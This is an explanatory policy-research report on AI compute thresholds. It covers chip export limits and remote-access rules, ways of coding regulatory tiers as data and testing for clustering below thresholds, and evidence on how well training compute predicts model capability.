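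Epoch AI found that the performance of chips in the largest training runs grew 1.41x a year. At that rate, chips take 6.7 years to become ten times faster, while training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months. A limit on chip performance can therefore stay current several times longer than a limit on training compute.

Memory bandwidth has grown at a similar rate, from about 2 terabytes a second for the best A100 in late 2020 to 8 for Blackwell in 2025, or roughly 1.4x a year. Over the same period, 16-bit arithmetic speed rose eightfold. The two measures can rank chips differently, so a rule that covers only one can miss chips that are strong on the other. The H20, for example, met the export limits on arithmetic speed but had high memory bandwidth.

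A fixed performance limit, like a fixed training threshold, covers more products as it ages, including ordinary ones such as gaming cards. Unlike a training threshold, it also becomes stricter for the buyers it is aimed at. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's rated arithmetic performance, but only a seventeenth of the newer Blackwell's. If BIS never changed the limits, the best chip China could buy without a licence would fall further behind every year.

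The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its chip export limits in January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said in its announcement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". If 21,000 TPP counts as the successor to 4,800, the limit rose 4.4-fold in 39 months, or about 1.6x a year, slightly faster than chip speeds grew. The comparison is rough because chips above 4,800 TPP still need a licence, which officials can refuse.

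Limits on total computing power have to keep up with much faster growth. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3x a year since 2022, so a fixed amount of computing power falls to a tenth of its original share in 23 months. If that growth continued, a country's cap of 790 million TPP would have shrunk to about 1/36 of its original share of the world total between January 2025 and the end of 2027, the period covered by the Framework's caps.

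The largest data centres had already exceeded the Framework's default cap for a whole country. The leading cluster in Epoch AI's forecast, about 83,000 H100s at the start of 2025, comes to 1.3 billion TPP, and the Blackwell chips that trained GPT-6 Astra come to at least 4 billion. The 400,000 chips planned for Astra's site would come to 16 billion, about 20 times the cap.

Falling prices make a fixed cap easier to reach. At about $36,000 per H100, filling the cap would have cost roughly $1.8 billion in 2025. If performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year, the same TPP would cost about $1 billion two years later. More countries could then afford to fill their caps, although a full cap would become less adequate for a frontier run over time.

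### Whether the limits held back total capacity

The export limits affected which chips Chinese companies could buy. It is harder to say whether they reduced the total computing power those companies could use, because a company can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them or renting better ones abroad.

Known training compute suggests that the limits had an effect. Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese model with a compute figure in Epoch AI's August 2026 table, used about a thirtieth of Grok 4's estimated compute. *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (The Tech Portal, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that in November 2026 Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before a new rule arrived. This also suggests an effect, because the companies would have had little reason to hurry if they could get enough good chips at home.

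But the same rush shows that, until November 2026, companies that could not import Blackwell-class chips could still rent time on them in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, out of all proportion to the size of their economies, while demand in China fell. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal. At $36,000 each, that would pay for about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the Framework's default cap for all of Malaysia. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, and this estimate does not show who used them. It does suggest that the caps would have affected this trade if BIS had enforced them, unless Megaspeed had obtained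 its own allocation.

Whether renting was ever legal is in dispute. BIS now says its October 2023 rule already covered chips installed abroad for a Chinese company, including one that is a data centre's main remote customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the export rules. Either way, companies built and rented out data centres for years as if this were allowed, so the 2023 rule did little to limit renting.

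Export limits are only one possible cause of the gap in training compute, so the gap is weaker evidence of their effect than it appears. American developers also have more money to spend, and some Chinese developers may have chosen smaller models because they are cheaper to run. The table of known models may also miss the largest Chinese runs, as it misses many American ones. None of these figures covers the chips that Chinese companies make themselves.

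The evidence that export limits affected the location and cost of Chinese computing power is much stronger than the evidence that they affected its total. Companies had to accept weaker chips at home or pay for capacity abroad, which constrains anyone assembling a very large cluster. But because the limits applied to chips crossing the border, they could not cap the computing power that companies used abroad.

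The November 2026 rule is the first to set a numerical limit on that remote use. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so the rule's effect on them will not be visible before mid-February 2027.

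## Coding tiers and thresholds as data

To study how a threshold works, an analyst has to turn the rule into a column of numbers, with one value for each model or country. There are several ways to do this for the same rule. In the table below, C is a model's training compute, T is the threshold, and M is the largest known training run up to the model's release.

| Coding | Value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
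| Above or below | 1 if C > T, otherwise 0 | Only the side of the line matters, so 1.1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26 count as equal |
| Rank numbers | 1, 2, 3 and so on for successive tiers | Every step from one tier to the next is equally large |
| Separate indicators | A yes-or-no column for each tier | Tiers may differ in any way, and their order carries no information |
| Distance from the threshold | log10(C / T) | Every tenfold increase matters equally, and nothing special happens at the line |
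| Distance from the largest run | log10(C / M) | A model's position among its contemporaries matters, and its absolute size does not |

The AI Act's additional duties for models with systemic risk begin at 10^25 FLOP, so a study of what those duties do should code models as above or below that threshold. Distance from the threshold is more useful for studying anything that grows gradually with compute. A regression can include both columns, in which case the above-or-below column measures any jump at the threshold on top of the gradual trend.

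Measuring a run's compute relative to the largest run at the time removes the effect of general growth in compute. A run of 10^25 FLOP was about half the size of the largest known run in March 2023 and a fiftieth of it in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses both a fixed threshold and a relative one. In its September 2025 edition, "large-scale" models are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, while "frontier" models are those among the ten largest at release, so the compute needed to qualify as "frontier" rises as developers train larger models.

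### Eight models coded five ways

The next table applies all five codings to eight models, using Epoch AI's compute estimates. The tiers begin at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the indicator column lists them in that order. Both distances are in orders of magnitude.

| Model | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Rank | Indicators | From 10^25 | From largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
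| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.58 | −0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.10 | −0.80 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1 | 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.66 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.82 | −0.88 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.18 | −1.52 |
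| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | −0.01 | −1.71 |

Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the later four models are larger than the earlier four.

| Coding | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 10^25 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | No change |
| Average rank | 1.75 | 2.00 | Slightly larger |
| Models in each tier | 1, 3, 0 | 1, 2, 1 | One more in the top tier, one fewer in the middle |
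| Average distance from 10^25 | 0.37 | 0.66 | Typical compute almost doubled |
| Average distance from the largest run | −0.23 | −1.03 | Much smaller relative to the largest run |

The same eight models therefore support three conclusions: they stayed the same, they grew, or they fell behind. Typical compute rose by a factor of 1.9, but fell from about three-fifths of the largest run to less than a tenth. A regulator counting the models with systemic-risk duties needs the first row of the table, while someone studying the gap between ordinary and record-breaking runs needs the last. Eight hand-picked models are not evidence about the industry as a whole, but the same disagreement can arise in a sample of hundreds.

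Above-or-below coding is also the most sensitive here to small changes in the estimates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3% below the threshold, so raising its estimate by 4% would turn "no change" into an increase from three models to all four. The average distance from 10^25 would barely change. An undisclosed training run larger than Grok 4's would affect only the last column, where it would make the later models look even smaller by comparison.

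### Ranks are not distances

Tier numbers are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no known distance between them. Coding 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 as 1, 2 and 3 treats a hundredfold step and a tenfold step as equal. Suppose a test score rises by 10 points with each order of magnitude, and models at the three thresholds score 40, 60 and 70. A straight line fitted to the ranks rises by 15 points per tier, which is too little for the first step and too much for the second. The line predicts about 87 for a further tier at 10^27, where the true score would be 80.

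An analyst who knows each model's compute can solve this problem by using the logarithm of compute instead of ranks. Special methods for ordinal data are useful when the analyst has only the tier. This can happen when a dataset gives only a model's legal class, or when the scale describes something without units, such as whether a rule is voluntary or binding.

For a tier used as a predictor, Bürkner and Charpentier (2020), in *Modelling monotonic effects of ordinal predictors in Bayesian regression models*, propose estimating the size of each step from the data. They number the categories from zero, so a scale with D steps runs from 0 to D. The effect of being in category x is then:

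effect = b × D × (ζ1 + ζ2 + … + ζx)

The coefficient b is the average difference between neighbouring categories, and its sign gives the direction. Each ζ is one step's share of the whole difference between the lowest and highest categories. The shares add up to 1 and none can be negative, so the effect cannot reverse direction along the scale. In the example with scores of 40, 60 and 70, there are two steps, b is 15, and the shares are two-thirds and one-third. The formula gives increases of 20 and 30 points above the lowest tier, as it should. Rank coding is the special case in which all the shares are equal.

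Monotonic effects are a compromise between the common treatments of separate indicators, which discard the order of the tiers, and rank numbers, which add distances that nobody measured. *A constrained regression model for an ordinal response with ordinal predictors* (2018) applies the same compromise without Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions about the answer. In simulations by Bürkner and Charpentier, monotonic effects predicted about as well as other methods for ordinal predictors, and sometimes better, when the true effect ran in one direction. Analysts can fit them with the R package brms.

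When a tier contains only two or three models, the data provide little information about the step sizes of a monotonic effect, and the estimates depend heavily on the prior assumptions. The method also treats each model's tier as known, so it does not correct for models placed in the wrong tier because of errors in their compute figures. The analyst also has to consider whether the effect should run in one direction. More compute usually improves performance, but stricter rules may not always reduce the number of models.

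### When the tier is the outcome

An analyst sometimes wants to explain the tier itself, for example why some countries have binding AI rules, others have voluntary ones and others have none. An ordered regression assumes that each country has an unobserved, continuous level of strictness, which cut-off points divide into the three observed tiers. It estimates the cut-offs together with the effects of the predictors. The model is called an ordered probit if it assumes that the unexplained part of strictness follows a normal distribution.

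Suppose the cut-offs are at 0 and 1.5, in units of one standard deviation of that curve. A country with a predicted strictness of 0.5 has a 31% chance of having no rules, a 53% chance of voluntary ones and a 16% chance of binding ones. If the predicted strictness rises to 1.5, those chances become 7%, 43% and 50%. The analyst gets a probability for each class without having to decide how much stricter "binding" is than "voluntary".

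*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) shows that treating ranks as measurements can lead researchers to detect effects that don't exist, miss effects that do, and reverse the order of two groups' averages. Every article the paper identified as analysing ordinal data in three psychology journals had treated the ranks this way. Averaging several ordinal ratings does not fix these errors, and there is no reliable way to detect them by analysing the ranks themselves. Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered probit or similar models, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give a practical tutorial.

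Averaging compute tiers can easily reverse a comparison between developers. For example, developer A might have two models of 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, and developer B one of 8 × 10^22 and one of 1.2 × 10^26. If models below 10^23 have rank 0, A's average rank is 1 and B's is 1.5, so B appears to train larger models. But the average base-10 logarithm of compute is 24.9 for A and 24.5 for B, so A's typical model used about 2.6 times as much compute. B has the higher average rank because its small model is ranked 0 despite being just below 10^23, while its large model is ranked 3 for being just above 10^26.

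### Country tiers mix policy with alliances

Country tiers need more careful coding than model tiers because they do not divide a single measured quantity. The AI Diffusion Framework's tiers ran from no cap on chips, to a fixed cap, to a presumption of denial, and the differences between these policies have no numerical size. Coding the tiers as separate indicator variables avoids assigning them one arbitrarily.

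A second problem remains because the government chose the top tier from among its partners. If countries in that tier bought more chips than others, the lack of a cap could explain it, but wealth, existing data centres and trust between governments also affect chip purchases directly. The Framework allows a check on this because the Bureau of Industry and Security never applied the caps. Any difference in purchases between the tiers in 2025 must therefore have come from other causes, or from buyers who expected the caps.

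Alliances should therefore have their own column. Poland belongs to NATO but was in the middle tier, so comparing NATO members in different tiers can partly separate the effects of tier and alliance. Following one country through a change in the rules is often more convincing, because its wealth and alliances change slowly. One example is to compare Malaysia before and after the licence requirement of November 2026. But the United States chose Malaysia because it suspected that buyers there would pass chips on, so Malaysia's imports might have changed even without the rule.

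### Datasets that already grade AI rules

Three research projects published in 2026 grade or classify countries' AI rules, and they handle ordinal scales in different ways.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, examines how prepared 24 countries are for risks from advanced AI. Its researchers answered 130 detailed questions, such as whether developers have a legal duty to report incidents, and used the answers to assign each country a letter tier on each of 22 indicators. They counted a rule as implemented only if they found evidence of enforcement, exercises or similar action. They report how many countries reach the top two tiers rather than averaging the letters. Only about a quarter reach those tiers for incident reporting. Counting countries this way respects the ordinal scale but loses the differences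 within each group.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring 25 criteria from 1, for an absent provision, to 5, for one specified in full. It scores legal force separately from detail. If the assessment covers only AI-specific instruments, the AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act get 5 for legal force and Singapore's voluntary framework gets 2, although Singapore's guidance may be more precise. Prabhakar and colleagues warn that the points on the scale are not equally spaced, but they still combine the scores into a weighted average, a practice that Liddell and Kruschke criticise. They recommend publishing the separate scores, which lets other researchers avoid the average. They have not yet scored any country's complete set of rules.

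*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of the three. It classifies individual provisions in 101 laws, guidelines and strategies from places without a frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Brazil. It also classifies each document by legal force, such as law in force, non-binding guidance or a proposal, and gives no country a total score. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea define the models they regulate partly by a quantitative trigger, so a column of compute thresholds would be blank for the other 18 jurisdictions.

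These datasets can mislead an analyst who uses them as they are. The World Internet Conference counts each EU regulation once each for France, Germany and Italy, so one law appears as three observations, and a statistical test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them most completely. They warn that the number of provisions measures the density of a country's rules, not the strength of the duties those rules impose.

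None of the three gives export controls a score. Prabhakar and colleagues treat them as background to a country's policy. An analyst can use the limits in the rules, but needs to record the legal consequence of each one. Most chips under the October 2022 TPP limit needed no licence, while a chip under the January 2026 limit still needs one, and only the way officials consider the application has changed. Comparing the limits alone would suggest a loosening, because Nvidia's best chip had 3.3 times the limit in 2022 and 1.9 times the new limit in 2026.

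### A codebook for thresholds

A codebook states what each column means, so that two people reading the same law fill it in the same way. For thresholds, it needs at least these fields:

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One row for each threshold in each version of a rule | California's SB 53 has two rows, one for all frontier developers and one for large ones |
| Dates | Adoption, start of application, amendment and repeal | New York's RAISE Act: amended March 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
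| Threshold | The exact number, unit and wording | More than 10^25 floating-point operations in the AI Act; more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" in California |
| What counts | Which steps of training belong in the total | Fine-tuning counts in both California and the EU |
| Joint conditions | One column per condition, and whether "and" or "or" joins them | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than 500 million dollars of revenue |
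| Legal status | Binding, indicative, voluntary, proposed or repealed | The 10^23 figure in the European guidelines is indicative |
| Ways in and out | Powers to add smaller models or release larger ones | The Commission can designate models below 10^25 |
| Consequence | The duty or licence that follows | Notification within two weeks |
| Model compute | Best estimate, range, method and date of the data | GPT-4: 2.1 × 10^25, inferred from second-hand reports |

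A model can exceed a compute threshold when the rule that set it is not in force, so the dataset needs one column for whether the model exceeds the threshold and another for whether the rule applied to it at the time. Grok 3 exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump had rescinded the federal order a month before the model's release. An analyst who codes only "above 10^26" would count it as covered by the order. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend fixing a cut-off date, listing every document in force by then, and saving later changes as a new version instead of overwriting the old scores.

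Joint conditions need the same separation. A developer with a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and revenue of 100 million dollars meets only one of California's two conditions for a safety framework. If the dataset records only "no framework required", readers can't tell whether compute or revenue was the reason, or whether the result would change if the legislature lowered one of the thresholds.

A blank cell can mean that the law sets no threshold, that the analyst did not find one, or that a developer did not disclose a model's compute, so each case needs its own code. Prabhakar and colleagues give the lowest score only when a complete search finds no provision, and otherwise mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. Schwab and colleagues distinguish a confirmed absence from "coverage uncertain". The World Internet Conference uses "No" whenever its researchers found no evidence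 in the listed sources, so users cannot tell a missing law from one that is hard to find.

It is better to keep models with undisclosed compute and give each a range than to delete them, because deletion would remove many of the largest models. According to DataHub, a site that republishes open data, Epoch AI's files include columns for lower and upper bounds, the estimation method, and a flag for models that may exceed 10^25 FLOP. An analyst can run the calculation twice, once with all the uncertain models below the threshold and once with all of them above. If the conclusion is the same both times, the missing figures do not affect it.

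The codebook should also name the version of any outside data. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI redefined its confidence field in terms of 90% intervals in June 2024 and clarified its criterion for frontier models in May 2025. Two studies that used the "frontier model" column a year apart may therefore have used different definitions. Copies of the data can also introduce errors. DataHub lists about 21,600 rows for the full database, although Epoch AI counts more than 3,700 models in it, perhaps because long notes break across several lines of the file.

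### Checking that two coders agree

Even with a good codebook, people read laws differently. The usual check is double coding, in which two people code the same provisions independently and compare results before discussing them. Percentage agreement overstates reliability because coders sometimes agree by chance. It also counts all disagreements equally, although confusing "no duty" with "binding" is worse than confusing "voluntary" with "binding".

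Weighted kappa, the statistic that Prabhakar and colleagues recommend for two coders, deals with both problems:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose that coders A and B each classify 20 provisions:

| | B: no duty | B: voluntary | B: binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no duty | 5 | 1 | 0 |
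| A: voluntary | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| A: binding | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Coders A and B agree on 15 provisions and are one step apart on the other five, so their average disagreement is 5/20, or 0.25 steps. Pairing A's codes with B's at random gives an average of 0.82 steps. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.82, or about 0.70, with linear weights, which count a two-step disagreement twice as much as a one-step disagreement. Quadratic weights count it four times as much and raise kappa to 0.78. Without weights, kappa is 0.62. Because the same codes give a different kappa under each weighting, researchers have to choose their weights in advance and report them.

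Linear weights also assume that the steps between classes are equal, the same assumption that made rank numbers misleading. For more than two coders, Prabhakar and colleagues suggest the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha, which sets the distance between two classes by how often the coders use those classes and the ones between them.

Expert review is useful but does not replace double coding. Schwab and colleagues assigned each jurisdiction to one researcher and asked outside experts to verify the findings. An expert can spot a missing law or a mistranslation that two coders would both overlook. But a reviewer who sees the first coder's answer tends to accept it in doubtful cases, so the review does not measure how often a second coder would have disagreed.

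### Testing whether models cluster below a threshold

With the data coded, an analyst can test whether developers limit the size of training runs to stay below a threshold. If they do, there should be more models than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it. Economists call this bunching and often look for it around tax thresholds.

A bunching test sorts models into narrow bands on the logarithmic scale, fits a smooth curve to the counts in the bands away from the threshold, and compares the number of models just below the threshold with the number the curve predicts. A density test estimates how common models are immediately below and immediately above the threshold, and checks for a jump between the two estimates. Both tests need each model's distance from the threshold, which above-or-below coding and tier numbers don't record.

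There are too few AI models for either test to be very sensitive. Suppose 20 models are within a factor of three of 10^25 FLOP, and each would be equally likely to fall above or below that line if the law had no effect. Only a split of 15 to 5 or more extreme would be significant at the usual 5% level. Even if developers responded to the law by moving half of the ten models expected above the line to below it, making the expected split 15 to 5, the test would detect the effect only about 62% of the time.

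Errors in the compute estimates obscure the pattern further. If a developer stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and outsiders' estimates have a 90% interval of a factor of three either way, about 44% of those estimates will be above 10^25. The estimates for a real cluster just below the threshold would therefore fall almost evenly on both sides of it. Round-number estimates can also create a false cluster, because round numbers often coincide with legal thresholds. Epoch AI's assumed figure for Inflection-2.5, for example, is exactly 10^25 FLOP.

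Even when compute estimates are good, a drop in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP proves little, because few models are that large with or without a law. Epoch AI notes that models far behind the frontier are less likely to be publicly documented, so the data for older thresholds undercount models below the line and can hide a cluster there. An analyst can look for a similar drop at values that no law uses, such as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and among models released before a rule was proposed. Finding one in either case would suggest that the law isn't the cause.

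The tests work better for chips because manufacturers publish exact specifications, but only a handful of products have been designed for the Chinese market. For models, the most useful data would be developers' own figures for runs that ended just under a threshold. Notifications to the European Commission will not provide these figures, since a provider that stays below 10^25 FLOP does not have to notify the Commission.

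## Testing whether models above a threshold are more capable

A compute threshold rests on the testable assumption that, among models released in the same period, those above the threshold are more capable than those below it. The comparison has to stay within one period because training methods improve, so a small model from 2025 can outperform a large one from 2023 even if compute predicts capability perfectly within each year.

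Regulators must also make the stronger assumption that models above the threshold are riskier. Capability is what a model can do when tested, whereas risk also depends on who uses the model and what safeguards it has. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives the example of two models with the same training compute, only one of which has had safety training. A threshold treats them alike, although the safety-trained model is much less dangerous. There is no accepted score for a model's overall risk, so the tests below measure capability.

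A model's capability varies by task. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166 and set a record on a version limited to mathematics. On the software engineering version, it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Epoch AI also has an index for cyber capabilities, which is closer to what legislators worry about.

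### From scaling laws to benchmark scores

The assumption comes from scaling laws. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a language model's loss falls as a power law when its training compute grows:

loss ∝ compute^(−α)

If α were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by 11%.

Researchers need a second step to get from loss to performance on tasks. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use an S-shaped curve, because a score cannot exceed 100%:

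ln(score / (1 − score)) = a + b × log10(compute) + period + developer + model

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The last three terms capture methods that spread through the field, one developer's own methods, and anything specific to a single model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, b is about 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

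Heim and Koessler point out that the original scaling laws describe only pre-training compute. They would therefore exclude post-training compute from the total used for legal thresholds, whereas the EU and California include it.

### How closely scores follow compute

In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) compared Epoch AI's compute estimates with models' scores on two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models below 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, but scores varied much more around the trend. The comparison leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates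 for them.

Mertens and colleagues studied a larger sample of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute explains 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores across the full sample, and 45% among 122 models from ten major developers. Many of the 809 models are adapted versions of the same base models, so the sample contains fewer independent training runs than models.

The relationship is also weaker among larger models, where the legal thresholds apply. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 1.10 in the smaller half but only 0.47 in the larger half. The smaller increase would raise a score of 50% to only 61%.

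Much of the remaining variation is between models from the same company. After allowing for compute, period and developer, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute to reach a given score as models at the 90th percentile. That gap is larger than the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds.

This spread gives a rough idea of how often more compute means a higher score. If efficiency is lognormal, a 41-fold range from the 10th to the 90th percentile implies a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude. For two models from the same developer and period, the chances are:

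| Difference in training compute | Chance that the model with more compute scores higher |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 63% |
| 3 times | 70% |
| 10 times | 87% |
| 100 times | 99% |

A threshold separates models well when they are far from it on either side and poorly when they are close. Models from different developers are harder to rank because the developers' methods also differ.

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but this result is less certain. They compare the best models in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and assume that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That figure is a speculative estimate from an outside website and is about 60 times the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's 2025 list. GPT-4 would also have been a better starting point than Llama 2, since it came out four months earlier and was more capable.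 When the researchers removed all the website's estimates, compute remained the largest cause of progress among the best remaining models, but this excluded the large proprietary models.

Compute seems to predict what developers can achieve with a model better than it predicts how any one version performs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the near-best score that post-trained models reach at each level of pre-training compute. This score rises steadily with compute, whereas the scores of models without post-training often fall. The paper also finds that three factors explain about 95% of the variation in benchmark scores, but only the first clearly rises with compute. An ability that depends mainly on the other two could therefore appear in models above or below a compute threshold.

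### Hooker's critique

Hooker published her critique in July 2024, when she led the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models. She concluded that compute thresholds as implemented at the time were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Hooker first argues that small models were catching up with large ones. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard, the average of the best daily scores rose from 38.6% to 77.2% in two years. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. Hooker attributes such results to better data, fine-tuning and other techniques that add few training operations. She also expects a future architecture to change the relationship between compute and performance again, as earlier ones did, which could make an existing threshold irrelevant.

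She then argues that nobody can justify a particular threshold. To choose between 10^25 and 10^26, a legislator would have to know how much compute it takes for dangerous abilities to appear. Researchers can predict loss from compute, but they have a poor record of predicting specific abilities. Some known harms already occur far below both thresholds. For example, larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, even among models much smaller than any the law singles out.

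Her third argument is that a FLOP count means little unless the law specifies which training stages to include and how to treat mixtures of experts, combined models and systems made of several models. Without such rules, developers can lower the count while keeping the capability. Even a precise count for one model would not reflect what a system can do when it links several models or gives them tools.

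Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes the same argument to policymakers and adds that thresholds could divert safety staff from existing risks. Both documents recommend thresholds that adjust as models change.

Later evidence supports some of the essay's argument. The 41-fold spread in efficiency confirms that compute is a loose guide to capability, even among models from the same company. Reasoning models, which appeared two months after the essay, strengthened her point about techniques that use little training compute. Her argument about dangerous abilities also stands, because the later studies predict benchmark scores and don't show how much compute a particular dangerous ability requires.

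Other parts have held up less well. Her main examples compare models by parameters, although a small model trained on more text can use as much compute as a larger one. They also compare models from different periods. Epoch AI also scores Llama 3 8B above Falcon 180B, by 116.6 to 111.3, but Llama 3 8B came out seven months later, so the comparison is better evidence of progress over time than of whether compute distinguishes more capable models from less capable ones released together. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines settled many of her questions about what to count, while the American state laws left most of them open.

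### What separates capability from training compute

Better training data lets a developer reach the same score with less compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft needed about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers did to reach the same MMLU-Pro score. Microsoft's phi-3-small, for example, came out five days after Meta's Llama 3 70B in April 2024. It had about a tenth as many parameters but a slightly higher ECI (122.3 against 119.1), although the uncertainty in both scores is larger than the gap. To use as much compute, phi-3-small would have had to process more than nine times as much text as Llama 3 70B.

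The estimate of Microsoft's advantage includes engineering and help from other companies' models, so the advantage may not come only from choosing better data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff at Google DeepMind, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote some of the training text for the later phi-4. Producing that text took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget.

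DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of its larger teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If the same compute ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European threshold. BERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for much larger models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, excludes distilled models when it estimates how capability depends on training compute, because their capability also depends on the teacher's compute. This makes the estimate cleaner, but it leaves out some of the models for which a compute threshold works worst.

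A model can become much more capable after pre-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 10% of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began, and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A base model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP would reach a total of 4.8 × 10^24 after such a stage, so its legal status in Europe would not change.

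OpenAI's o1 shows a similar jump, but its gain comes partly from computing for longer when it answers. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which Epoch AI believes was its base model. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. At Denain's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase, the same 29-point gain from pre-training alone would take about 260 times as much compute.

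A user can improve a finished model's results by using more inference compute, either letting the model reason for longer or having it generate several answers and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning. In the chart, performance does not level off as inference compute grows 10,000-fold. The paper concludes that using more inference compute could bring a model below a training threshold up to the level of models above it.

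Older models often stop improving beyond a certain amount of inference compute, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times as much might waste most of it. Counting inference compute toward the legal threshold would not work well, because the same model would then be above or below the threshold depending on how someone used it.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Under those estimates, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and then improved in this way could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

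### Specialised biological models

A model trained on protein or DNA sequences may help design biological agents while using far less compute than a chatbot, so the 2023 US order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for such models. By mid-2024, according to Hooker, the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold about sixfold, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. But xTrimoPGLM's total of about 6 × 10^23 operations was still only about 0.6% of the general threshold of 10^26.

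Hooker saw no sign that the models above 10^23 were clearly riskier than earlier ones, so the lower threshold may have produced false alarms. It could also miss models, because a developer could keep biological sequences below half of the training data and be subject to the general threshold instead. Galactica-120B, a model trained on scientific text, had some ability to work with biological sequences but would probably not have counted as a biological model.

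Neither the AI Act nor the three state laws have a separate threshold for biology. A model that produces only protein sequences probably falls outside the European rules, however much compute was used to train it, because it doesn't generate language, images or video.

General benchmarks do not help to find dangerous biological models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) while being very capable in its own field. A test based on the ECI therefore cannot show whether a threshold catches them.

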